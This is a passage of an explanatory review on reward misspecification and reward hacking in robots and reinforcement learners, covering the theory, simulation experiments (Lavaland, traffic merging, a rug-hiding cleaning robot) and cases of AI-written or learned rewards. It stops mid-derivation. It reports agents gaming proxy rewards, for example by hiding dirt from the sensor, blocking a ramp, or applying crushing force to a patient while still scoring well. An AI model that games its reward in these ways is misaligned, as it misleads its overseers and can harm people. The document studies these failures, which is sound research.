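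A change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose the demonstrator discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. Adding 90 points to the first step of a two-step route and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the route's total discounted reward unchanged, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If an engineer later gives the robot a discount factor of 0.95 so that it plans further ahead, the same edit lowers the total by 5 points, and larger edits lower it proportionally more.

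Both papers rely on the assumption that a reward may depend on where an action happens to lead, as Reward B does by rewarding slipping. If the reward depends only on the state and the chosen action, this form of ambiguity disappears. Few engineers would write anything like Reward B. Skalse and Abate describe their study as "essentially a worst-case analysis" and point out that a program that prefers simple rewards could do well with high probability if the true reward is simple. In the delivery robot example, however, both rewards are simple, and a preference for simplicity would not have supplied a penalty for a wet floor that never appeared in the data.

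More encouragingly, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that if experts pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, their behaviour can determine that reward completely, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The environments differ enough if a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has a rank one less than twice the number of states. The reward is easier to determine when it depends only on a short list of known features.

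The experts in this theory sometimes choose a worse action, but the worse it is, the less often they choose it. How often they make a mistake therefore indicates how much reward it loses. An expert who crosses the grass on one trip in a hundred reveals more about the grass penalty than a robot that always takes the road. An engineer who checks only the robot's preferred route does not get this information.

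Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Some of the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless, because a bonus for sunshine doesn't change the behaviour of a robot that can't control the weather.

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on examples it has not seen. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose one in 1,000 recorded deliveries goes through the wet corridor, and a reward model overrates the corridor by 30 points but scores everything else perfectly. Its average error is 0.03 points, but a planner that uses the model will take the corridor whenever it can and lose 25 points of true reward each time.

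Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but the required level depends on the data. In this example an average error below 0.025 would be enough, because the model would then overrate the corridor by less than 25 points and still rate the road higher. If only one delivery in a million went through the corridor, the average error would have to be 1,000 times smaller.

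### The arithmetic of late discovery

A deployed fleet makes far more runs than any test programme, so rare edge cases tend to appear after release. Suppose an edge case arises in 1 run in 10,000. The chance of meeting it at least once in 1,000 test runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A fleet that makes 20,000 runs a day would meet it about twice daily. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it in testing, the designer would need about 30,000 runs, which the fleet completes in a day and a half.

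A clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so at 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate just under 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a fleet making 20,000 runs a day would fail about 60 times a day.

Fixing faults as they appear in testing can leave most of them in place. Suppose the reward has 50 faults, each of which appears in 1 run in 10,000. On average, 1,000 test runs reveal about five of them. If the designer corrects those five, a fleet making 20,000 runs a day still encounters the other 45 about 90 times a day.

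These figures assume that each test run is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet in use. Real tests are usually less informative, because many runs take place in the same few buildings. If 1 flat in 100 has a hall narrow enough to cause trouble, a designer who tests in five flats has about a 5 per cent chance of including one, however many runs the robot makes in each. Among 10,000 customers, about 100 will have such a hall, and some will see the problem every day. A designer who deliberately looks for awkward places can do much better than one who picks flats at random.

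Average scores won't reveal the problem either. If the delivery robot meets the wet corridor on 1 trip in 10,000, its average true score falls by 0.0025 points, far less than the ordinary variation between trips. In any case, the robot's software records only the proxy score, which rises by 5 points when the robot takes the corridor, so anyone monitoring that score would take the dangerous trip for a good one.

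### Why optimisation makes this worse

The arithmetic so far has treated failures as random, but a robot that optimises its reward tends to choose behaviours that the proxy overrates. Suppose a building has 100 routes, 99 of them equally good and one dangerous, and the dangerous one gets the highest proxy score. A robot that picked routes at random would take the dangerous one on 1 trip in 100, while a planner that maximises the proxy score would take it every time.

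Errors in the opposite direction don't make up for this. If the proxy underrates a safe route, the robot avoids it and perhaps loses a few seconds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues summarise a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about proxies that leave out some of the features that matter. Optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, provided that each further gain is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of something else.

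*Correlated Proxies* gives a formula for how much an engineer can rely on a proxy that usually tracks the true reward. The *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bound starts from a base policy under which the two rewards have correlation r. If optimisation raises the proxy reward by g standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's.

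With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 3 standard deviations, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least about 1.4 if χ² is 16. If χ² is 100, the lower bound drops to about −1.5 for the same proxy gain, so the correlation no longer rules out a fall in the true reward.

Learned rewards are especially vulnerable to this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that proxy scores tend to track real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes a policy towards behaviour that was rare in the evaluator's training data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a wider literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people or machines optimise it. The shared finding is that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with stronger optimisation.

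Krakovna and colleagues warned that a better algorithm may also find solutions that a weaker one would miss. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task. In that experiment, a stronger learning method found a cartwheeling motion that beat previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

Strong optimisation helps the designer find faults in the reward when the robot can perform the overrated behaviour during testing, as the Lego arm did when it flipped the brick. The faults that survive testing are therefore mostly those that the design environments gave the robot no opportunity to exploit.

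### The objection that this is ordinary distribution shift

This problem is largely not special to rewards. Machine-learning systems often fail on data that differ from their training data, a problem known as distribution shift, and a robot in an unfamiliar building is one example. Skalse and Abate describe the move to a new environment as distributional shift. Testing in more varied places helps with both flawed rewards and other failures under distribution shift. A program that notices unfamiliar surroundings and slows the robot down or calls for help can also help with both.

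However, the delivery robot may make no wrong predictions. It may detect the water, estimate that the journey will take exactly 15 seconds and arrive on time. If its forecast had been wrong, its logs would have recorded the late arrival, and the robot could have learned from it. But no error appears when the objective is wrong, because the trip goes as planned.

The small lawn is a harder case for a program that detects unfamiliar surroundings. The designer had already tested the robot on 4 metres of grass, and this lawn has only 2. Neither the grass nor the length of the trip is unusual. Only the exchange rate of 5 seconds per metre is new, and a detector that checks each feature separately would miss it.

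The robot also causes part of the shift itself. A robot that optimises a faulty reward steers towards situations where the fault increases its reward, whereas an ordinary image recognition program does not affect which photographs it is given. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) penalises a policy according to how far its behaviour departs from that of a reference policy, which discourages the policy from creating a large shift. This would not help if the reference policy already drove through wet corridors.

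The objection is strongest for reward models. A reward model predicts how a person would judge a piece of behaviour, so when it overrates behaviour in the wet corridor, the objective is wrong because the prediction is wrong. Better data about wet corridors would correct both. A missing penalty in a hand-written reward is not a prediction error, so more data will not add the penalty unless someone has set up a way for data to change the reward.

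### How often real rewards fail

Mathematics can show that late failures are possible and why tests miss them, but not how often they occur. The rate of 1 in 10,000 above and the grass and floor penalties are assumptions.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It draws on economics, including Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 proof that workers with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Nearly every robot reward leaves something out, so the argument would apply to nearly every robot. But an omission does no harm until the robot is in an environment where sacrificing the missing quantity earns more reward. The delivery robot's missing penalty would never matter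 on a campus where the floors are always dry.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues are more cautious, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones that a learning program would never find. In their example, a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes would get a low proxy score but a high true one. They judged in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

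To measure how often such failures occur, researchers would need to run robots with rewards that engineers actually use, in a representative sample of deployment environments, and judge the results by something other than the proxy. They would also need to record how long the engineers had tested each reward, since a failure rate measured after an afternoon of testing is weak evidence about a robot that has already been in use for a year.

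## Simulation experiments with a deliberately flawed reward

Outside a simulator, nobody can calculate how much true reward a robot loses, because nobody has written the true reward down. Some researchers therefore build a simulated world, write a true reward for it, and give the robot a different reward, called the proxy. They can then score every run by both rewards, but they have to choose the proxy's flaw themselves.

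### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a ground robot with a deliberately flawed reward. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward does not penalise lava, so when the map contains lava, the robot drives straight through it.

The proposed remedy, inverse reward design, treats the reward that the designer, Alice, wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. Her test map had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same trips there. A robot with a record of that map can infer that the two rewards are equally plausible as the one she wanted.

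The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the design environment, as judged by the true reward. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ and w\* are the proxy and true weights, and M̃ is the design environment. E is the expectation over the trajectories ξ that the robot follows when it optimises the proxy in M̃. The parameter β represents the skill of the designer, who picks proxies at random when β is 0 and almost always picks one of the best when β is large.

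Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the candidate's probability before considering the proxy, and φ̃ lists the average feature values that the proxy produces in the design environment. Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z(w\*), a candidate that gave high scores to all behaviour would look likely whichever proxy the designer wrote.

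Suppose Alice's map offers a dirt path and a grass shortcut, and she can write only two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot along the path. Three candidates for the true reward start out equally likely:

| Candidate true reward | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Path worth 2 points more, lava costs nothing | 47% | 50% |
| Path worth 2 points more, lava costs 10 points | 47% | 50% |
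| Shortcut worth 2 points more, lava costs nothing | 6% | 0.1% |

If Alice is more skilful, she gives stronger evidence about grass, but the two lava penalties remain equally likely because lava did not affect any trip on her map.

The robot still has to act on these probabilities. If it planned for the average of the candidates, it would behave as though the average were the true reward, and its uncertainty would make no difference. Hadfield-Menell's team instead drew a sample of plausible rewards and had the robot choose the trajectory with the best score under the least favourable one:

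ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

A more cautious version, which picks the least favourable reward separately at every step, was substantially more reliable, probably because it needs only one sampled reward that penalises lava. The whole-trip version needs a single sampled reward that captures the worst case for every terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route looks worst. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by setting the average feature values from the design map to zero. They suspect this worked because the test maps, apart from the lava, resembled the design map.

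Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. One shortcut is to estimate Z from a random sample of proxies. Another is to assume that the designer demonstrated the proxy's best behaviour β times and apply inverse reinforcement learning to those imaginary demonstrations.

### The Lavaland experiment

The simulated robot moved in four directions on a grid. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

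In the side-effect condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the design map gave no evidence about the lava weight. In the broken-correlation condition, the robot had two sensors that both identified terrain correctly on the design map. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. In both conditions, a program picked the proxy at random.

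In a harder condition, the robot could not observe the terrain type directly. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and no number stood for lava. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one variant, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains to predict the values directly from the 50 numbers. In another, they trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and assigned each label its value.

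Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, in both the side-effect and the broken-correlation conditions. The results were similar for the linear formula, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which has to give lava one of its three familiar labels. If the classifier labelled each of five lava cells on a map "target" a third of the time, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one false target.

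The lava rate does not measure whether caution kept robots from reaching the target or slowed them down, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would avoid a giant pot of gold that its designer had not mentioned.

They also list technical limits. The inference requires slow planning, which makes the method hard to apply to complex environments. The rewards are linear, so the method would probably fail if, for example, the robot's features were the terrain's red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of those is unlikely to express what Alice wants. The model of the designer is simple and does not allow for systematic mistakes. No human designer took part in the experiment.

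The researchers expected that asking the designer questions would work better than caution alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea, and later methods, such as He and Dragan's and the one in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also collect more human input.

Lavaland's robot makes a new plan for every map, so it responds to the flaw at once. A robot with a learned policy may respond only if it keeps learning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses an experiment that can separate these cases. Agents first learn a policy and then move to an environment with a planted flaw. In one task, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but the new environment gives 5 points for pressing a cell that moves it down. Some agents keep learning there, while others use a frozen copy of the earlier policy.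 If only the agents that kept learning got worse at the intended task, continued learning would be the cause, as it might be for a humanoid that discovers sliding after release.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the earlier warning about better learning algorithms. They trained agents on flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, how finely they could control their actions, how noisy their observations were, and how long they trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain capability level and the true reward dropped sharply.

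Their environments include simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and a diabetes patient. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars join a highway among human drivers. The true reward is based on commute time, while the proxy is based on average speed. The pandemic agent sets lockdown rules under a proxy that omits their political consequences. The diabetes agent gives insulin under a proxy based on treatment cost instead of the patient's health.

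Pan and colleagues sort such flaws into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies to the same environments. A misweighted proxy has the right features in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as commute time with speed. A proxy with the wrong scope measures behaviour over too narrow a domain. These types can overlap. The paper classes the missing political cost as ontological, but it could also count as misweighting, because omitting a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

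A simple example shows how average speed can rise even as total commute time increases. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and five on the ramp, with an autonomous car at the front of the ramp. If it merges normally, all 25 cars travel at 15 metres per second. If it stops, the highway cars speed up to 25 metres per second and the ramp cars stand still, which raises the average to 20. Over 1.5 kilometres, normal merging results in a total travel time of 2,500 seconds. With the ramp blocked, the highway cars need only 1,200 seconds in total, but after ten minutes the five waiting cars have added 3,000, bringing the total to 4,200, and it keeps rising.

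In the same example, the failure can appear only once the learner passes a threshold of ability. Suppose merging slowly would hold everyone to 12 metres per second. A weak learner that tries small changes finds that braking lowers the average speed, so it keeps merging normally. A stronger learner that tries a complete stop finds that stopping scores higher than merging. The true reward then collapses without a gradual decline that might have warned the engineer. Pan and colleagues considered such jumps a problem for safety monitoring and proposed that researchers develop detectors for abnormal policies.

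In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan measured how much reward hacking affects the true reward in these environments. They also used a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy plus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour | Trained on the true reward |
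|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The reference policy represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving in the traffic simulator. Under that policy, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so an engineer who checked the proxy against recorded traffic would have found it reasonable. After training on the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the ramp, which human drivers rarely do. These figures compare a reference policy with fully trained ones, so they measure the size of the fall but not the level of capability at which it happens.

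The penalty in the fourth column depends on which situations the policy reaches and what it does in them. Penalising only unusual actions worked less well, and did not clearly improve on the reference policy in the pandemic or glucose simulator. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the small changes add up and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which an engineer with a real robot could not do.

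Each capability that Pan and colleagues varied corresponds to an ordinary robot upgrade: a larger network, finer motor control, a better camera or a longer training run. A reward that passed its tests with the old learner may fail with the new one on the same test track, so the engineer has to repeat the tests after each upgrade.

Greater capability does not always make reward hacking worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same software. Stronger language models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had one. These agents also receive a written specification, and the stronger ones are better at inferring the intent behind it. A traffic controller that receives only a numerical reward has no specification from which to infer intent.

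*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into small gridworlds designed to test safety. Training them on the visible reward with reinforcement learning raised that reward but did not improve the hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

### A cleaning robot with a rug

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) turned the imagined example of a cleaning robot that hides clutter into an experiment. The simulated room is a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that look clean, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

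Osei first compared sensor scores with deliveries for two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and made no deliveries. The policy that did the task as intended had nearly the same average sensor score, 23.9, but averaged 3.6 deliveries.

A learning agent then trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reward in one fixed layout. Its final policy scored 23 on the sensor, covered two patches and delivered nothing. Osei trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying it at the end. This agent also scored 23, but it covered nothing and made two deliveries.

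The comparison cannot show how much the penalty contributed, because the second agent also had 800 episodes and 20 demonstrations of cleaning that did not exploit the flawed reward. Half of every training batch came from those demonstrations. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent. The demonstrations therefore seem to account for much of the second agent's improvement over the first.

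Osei also proves that in this room the proxy gain equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events. If a program stopped the robot after K such events, deliveries could fall short of the proxy gain by at most K. Osei reports that both trained agents satisfied the equation exactly, but the figures for the first agent are slightly inconsistent. The sensor count starts at 20, so a final score of 23 means that three patches no longer looked dirty, but Osei uses a gain of only two in the equation.

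The second agent's tally gives a gain of three, two deliveries and one penalised event. As it covered nothing, it must have picked up one patch and never delivered it, although the paper describes the policy as never doing this. The agent may have left the patch undelivered partly because it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. When it picks up dirt at least 14 steps before the end of the episode, the discounted value of the final penalty of 2 is smaller than the 1 point it gains. Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to inefficient navigation.

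The proof works because Osei knew every way dirt could disappear from the sensor's view. If the room had a sofa, a robot that pushed dirt under it would gain proxy reward without a delivery or a penalty. Osei could write an exact penalty because the flaw was planted, but a designer cannot do this for a flaw they have overlooked.

The researchers' choice of gap also determines much of what such an experiment finds. In Lavaland, the researchers put the lava in the test maps, and a share below 5 per cent would probably have made the literal robot look safer. The failure rates from these studies do not estimate how often engineers make such mistakes, or how often robots meet the conditions that expose them. The gaming in Osei's room appeared during training, so it is not evidence about late discovery either.

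The "true" reward is also a formula that researchers wrote or a model they trained. In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model because they found that a policy optimised enough could exploit it too.

### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng return to Lavaland's worst-case planning in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the robot to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This avoids having to solve a planning problem for each candidate, because a formula gives the worst case directly. If a policy raises the proxy reward by g standard deviations, the true reward rises by at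 least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations, where χ² again measures how far behaviour has moved from the reference policy. For a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 3 and a χ² of 16, this guarantees a gain of about 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

In the traffic simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004 on this paper's scale. Laidlaw and colleagues' method reached −666 and the new method reached −750, about three quarters of the improvement, but the new method's worst-case score was −268 standard deviations instead of about −19,600. This is partly expected because the new method trains on the worst-case score. A fairer test used 1,000 random rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels in both the traffic and pandemic simulators.

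A second version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which rules out many far-fetched candidates. Its advantage shrank when the researchers evaluated it with features missing from the proxy, as happens when a designer forgets a feature. In the pandemic simulator, its worst-case score fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the evaluation could also count political cost.

The correlation does not constrain the reward in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst possible reward there can be arbitrarily low. In theory, the robot therefore avoids all such situations, whether they contain lava or pots of gold. In practice, a neural network has to recognise unfamiliar situations. It detected none in the pandemic and glucose simulators under any method, though Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

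The results also depend heavily on r, which the engineer has to choose. The researchers trained their main method with nine values of r in each of four environments. By my count of their published scores, only 13 of the 36 settings produced a policy that earned more true reward than the reference policy.

 In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by the worst-case score, which does not require the true reward, and the chosen setting beat the reference policy in all four environments. In the tomato gridworld, however, they chose r = 0.4 even though six other values had better worst-case scores. They may have chosen it because at that value the robot spent the least time in situations unknown to the reference policy.

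They also suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which someone supplies the true reward. With 100 independent situations and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. In the traffic simulator, a setting of 0.4 beat the reference policy and settings of 0.5 and 0.6 did worse than it, but all three fall within this interval. The sample would also come from situations that the reference policy visits, so if that policy had never met lava, labelling more of them would not show how heavily to penalise lava.

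## Experiments on rewards written or learned by AI models

In the simulation experiments, researchers knew what was wrong with each reward because they had added the flaw deliberately. Many engineers now have an AI model write the reward as code or score videos of the robot. The model may make mistakes that nobody has identified. Researchers can still measure the harm if they separately record what the robot did, for example by logging the position of every object in the simulator.

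### Reward code from a language model

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, automates the trial-and-error design that He and Dragan describe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, sets out how it works:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions in Python.
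2. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward function.
3. The system measures how well each policy performs the task.
4. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy did best and gives the language model a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training. The model writes a revised batch, and the loop starts again.

In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards. All eight passed the automatic checks for coding errors, but the policies they produced had success rates ranging from zero to 89 per cent.

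Eureka's search trains each policy on a reward written by a language model, then uses a separate task score to decide which rewards to keep. If the task score is wrong, the search favours rewards that exploit the error. The search also tests each reward only in the environment where its policy trained, so it cannot distinguish two rewards that differ only in other environments. Booth and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who design rewards by trial and error have a similar problem with overfitting.

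A later system by Ma's group, DrEureka, prepares policies for real robots. It prompts the language model for a reward that produces stable, smooth motion. After the reward search, it tests how far each physical quantity in the simulator, such as friction, can change before the policy fails. The language model uses these ranges to set varied training conditions, and the team compares the resulting policies on the real robot.

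Comparing policies on the robot can catch one that works only in simulation. But the comparison comes after the reward search has ended, so a failure counts against one set of training conditions and does not lead to a new reward. If every policy failed because the reward omitted something about the real robot, someone would have to notice the omission and restart the search.

### High scores and strange behaviour

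The researchers compared six published systems on up to 21 simulated tasks. They also combined a few simple design choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second overall. When task scores improved, the written rewards had not necessarily moved closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks.

To test this, they measured the distance between the two kinds of reward on a scale where 0 means both have the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten manipulation tasks, the distance stayed at about 0.2 for Eureka and two other systems. Across four systems, five rounds of revision significantly reduced the distance in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and increased it in 10. We would expect this if many different rewards can produce good behaviour in one environment. The experiment did not test whether the written rewards would produce good behaviour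 in another environment.

Unwanted behaviour can also earn a good task score. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The policies included 67 for a simulated humanoid meant to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

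The reference reward for walking combines terms for upright posture, forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these requires the robot to alternate legs. To check that the strange movements were not an accident of training, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine trained policies.

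These results are mainly evidence that the benchmark's reference reward is flawed. The policies trained on rewards that the language model wrote, but the hand-written programs show that the reference reward could be exploited without those rewards. An automated search that selects candidates by such a reward will keep the ones that exploit it.

In a more worrying case, a simulated care robot was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. This is well into the range of severe pain under a standard for robots that work near people. The reference reward includes a term for contact force, so the designers had not overlooked force altogether. The same benchmark has a second reward that represents human preferences,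 and the policy scored poorly on it.

Only two people, both of them study authors, rated the clips. They did not know which system had produced each clip, but they did know the study's purpose. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). The humanoid was an easy case, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A robot's owner may also accept an odd gait, but not a crushing force on a patient's arm.

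Some of the systems have no task score. Instead, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, judges the robot from video frames. In this study, the judge sometimes scored clips in which the outcome was hidden from the camera, the same problem as with the claw that only appeared to grasp its object. The researchers noticed this when they watched the clips, and they rendered them again from better angles.

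### Rewards from video

Code can compute a reward from a drawer's position only if it has access to that position. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that such quantities are often noisy or unavailable outside a simulator. A reward model that uses video instead needs only a camera and an instruction.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to watch a complete attempt and grade it from 1 to 5. Most of the available robot videos showed successes, so the researchers made failures from them by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched what the robot did, or by cutting the video off before the robot finished the task.

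Rewards of this kind have improved robots' performance on real-world tasks. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, raised the success rate on four tasks from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used a learned reward to give more weight to the better parts of the training data, and improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all four of their tasks.

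In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots that began by moving at random. Their reward model describes in words what has changed in the video, then estimates progress towards the goal. With this as their only source of reward, robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, compared with fewer than ten when other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the reward.

Schroeder and colleagues also warn that policies quickly find behaviour that general-purpose models misjudge, because these models handle partly hidden scenes and unfamiliar images poorly. The robot then earns a high reward without doing the task. Counting successes reveals this problem, but a bad habit is harder to detect when the robot learns it while getting better at its task.

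### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a habit. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

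The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations, then trained for 5,040 attempts on scores from Robometer, a reward model that another team had published earlier in 2026. For each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and returned a probability of success. For comparison, other copies of the policy trained on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

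Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8-billion-parameter version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

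The last figure, +1.6, is within the margin of error, so the simulator's measure raised only the success rate. The team later repeated the main comparison with new training runs. Over all eight runs per reward, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measure. Since the task, the starting policy and the learning method were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

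The developers' recipe ends an attempt as soon as Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, and penalises the robot for every step until then. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but in only 73 per cent of successes. It also crossed that threshold earlier when the robot opened the wrong drawer, so the total penalty was smaller for those attempts.

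The wrong-drawer failures carried over to a real robot. The researchers ran policies trained only in simulation on a Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for each reward and 120 for the starting policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent with the starting policy to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the simulator's measure.

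To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues scored the same simulated attempts under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all the scores fell close to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the right one. This fault would do no harm in a cabinet with only one drawer.

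### Why the good and bad outcomes grew together

Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On the starting policy's attempts, it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. To explain why training still increased the failures, Luo and colleagues used a standard description of reinforcement learning that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. The trained policy π maximises

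E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting policy and KL is a measure of how different the two policies are. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. If we set the derivative with respect to the probability of each possible attempt τ to zero, the solution is

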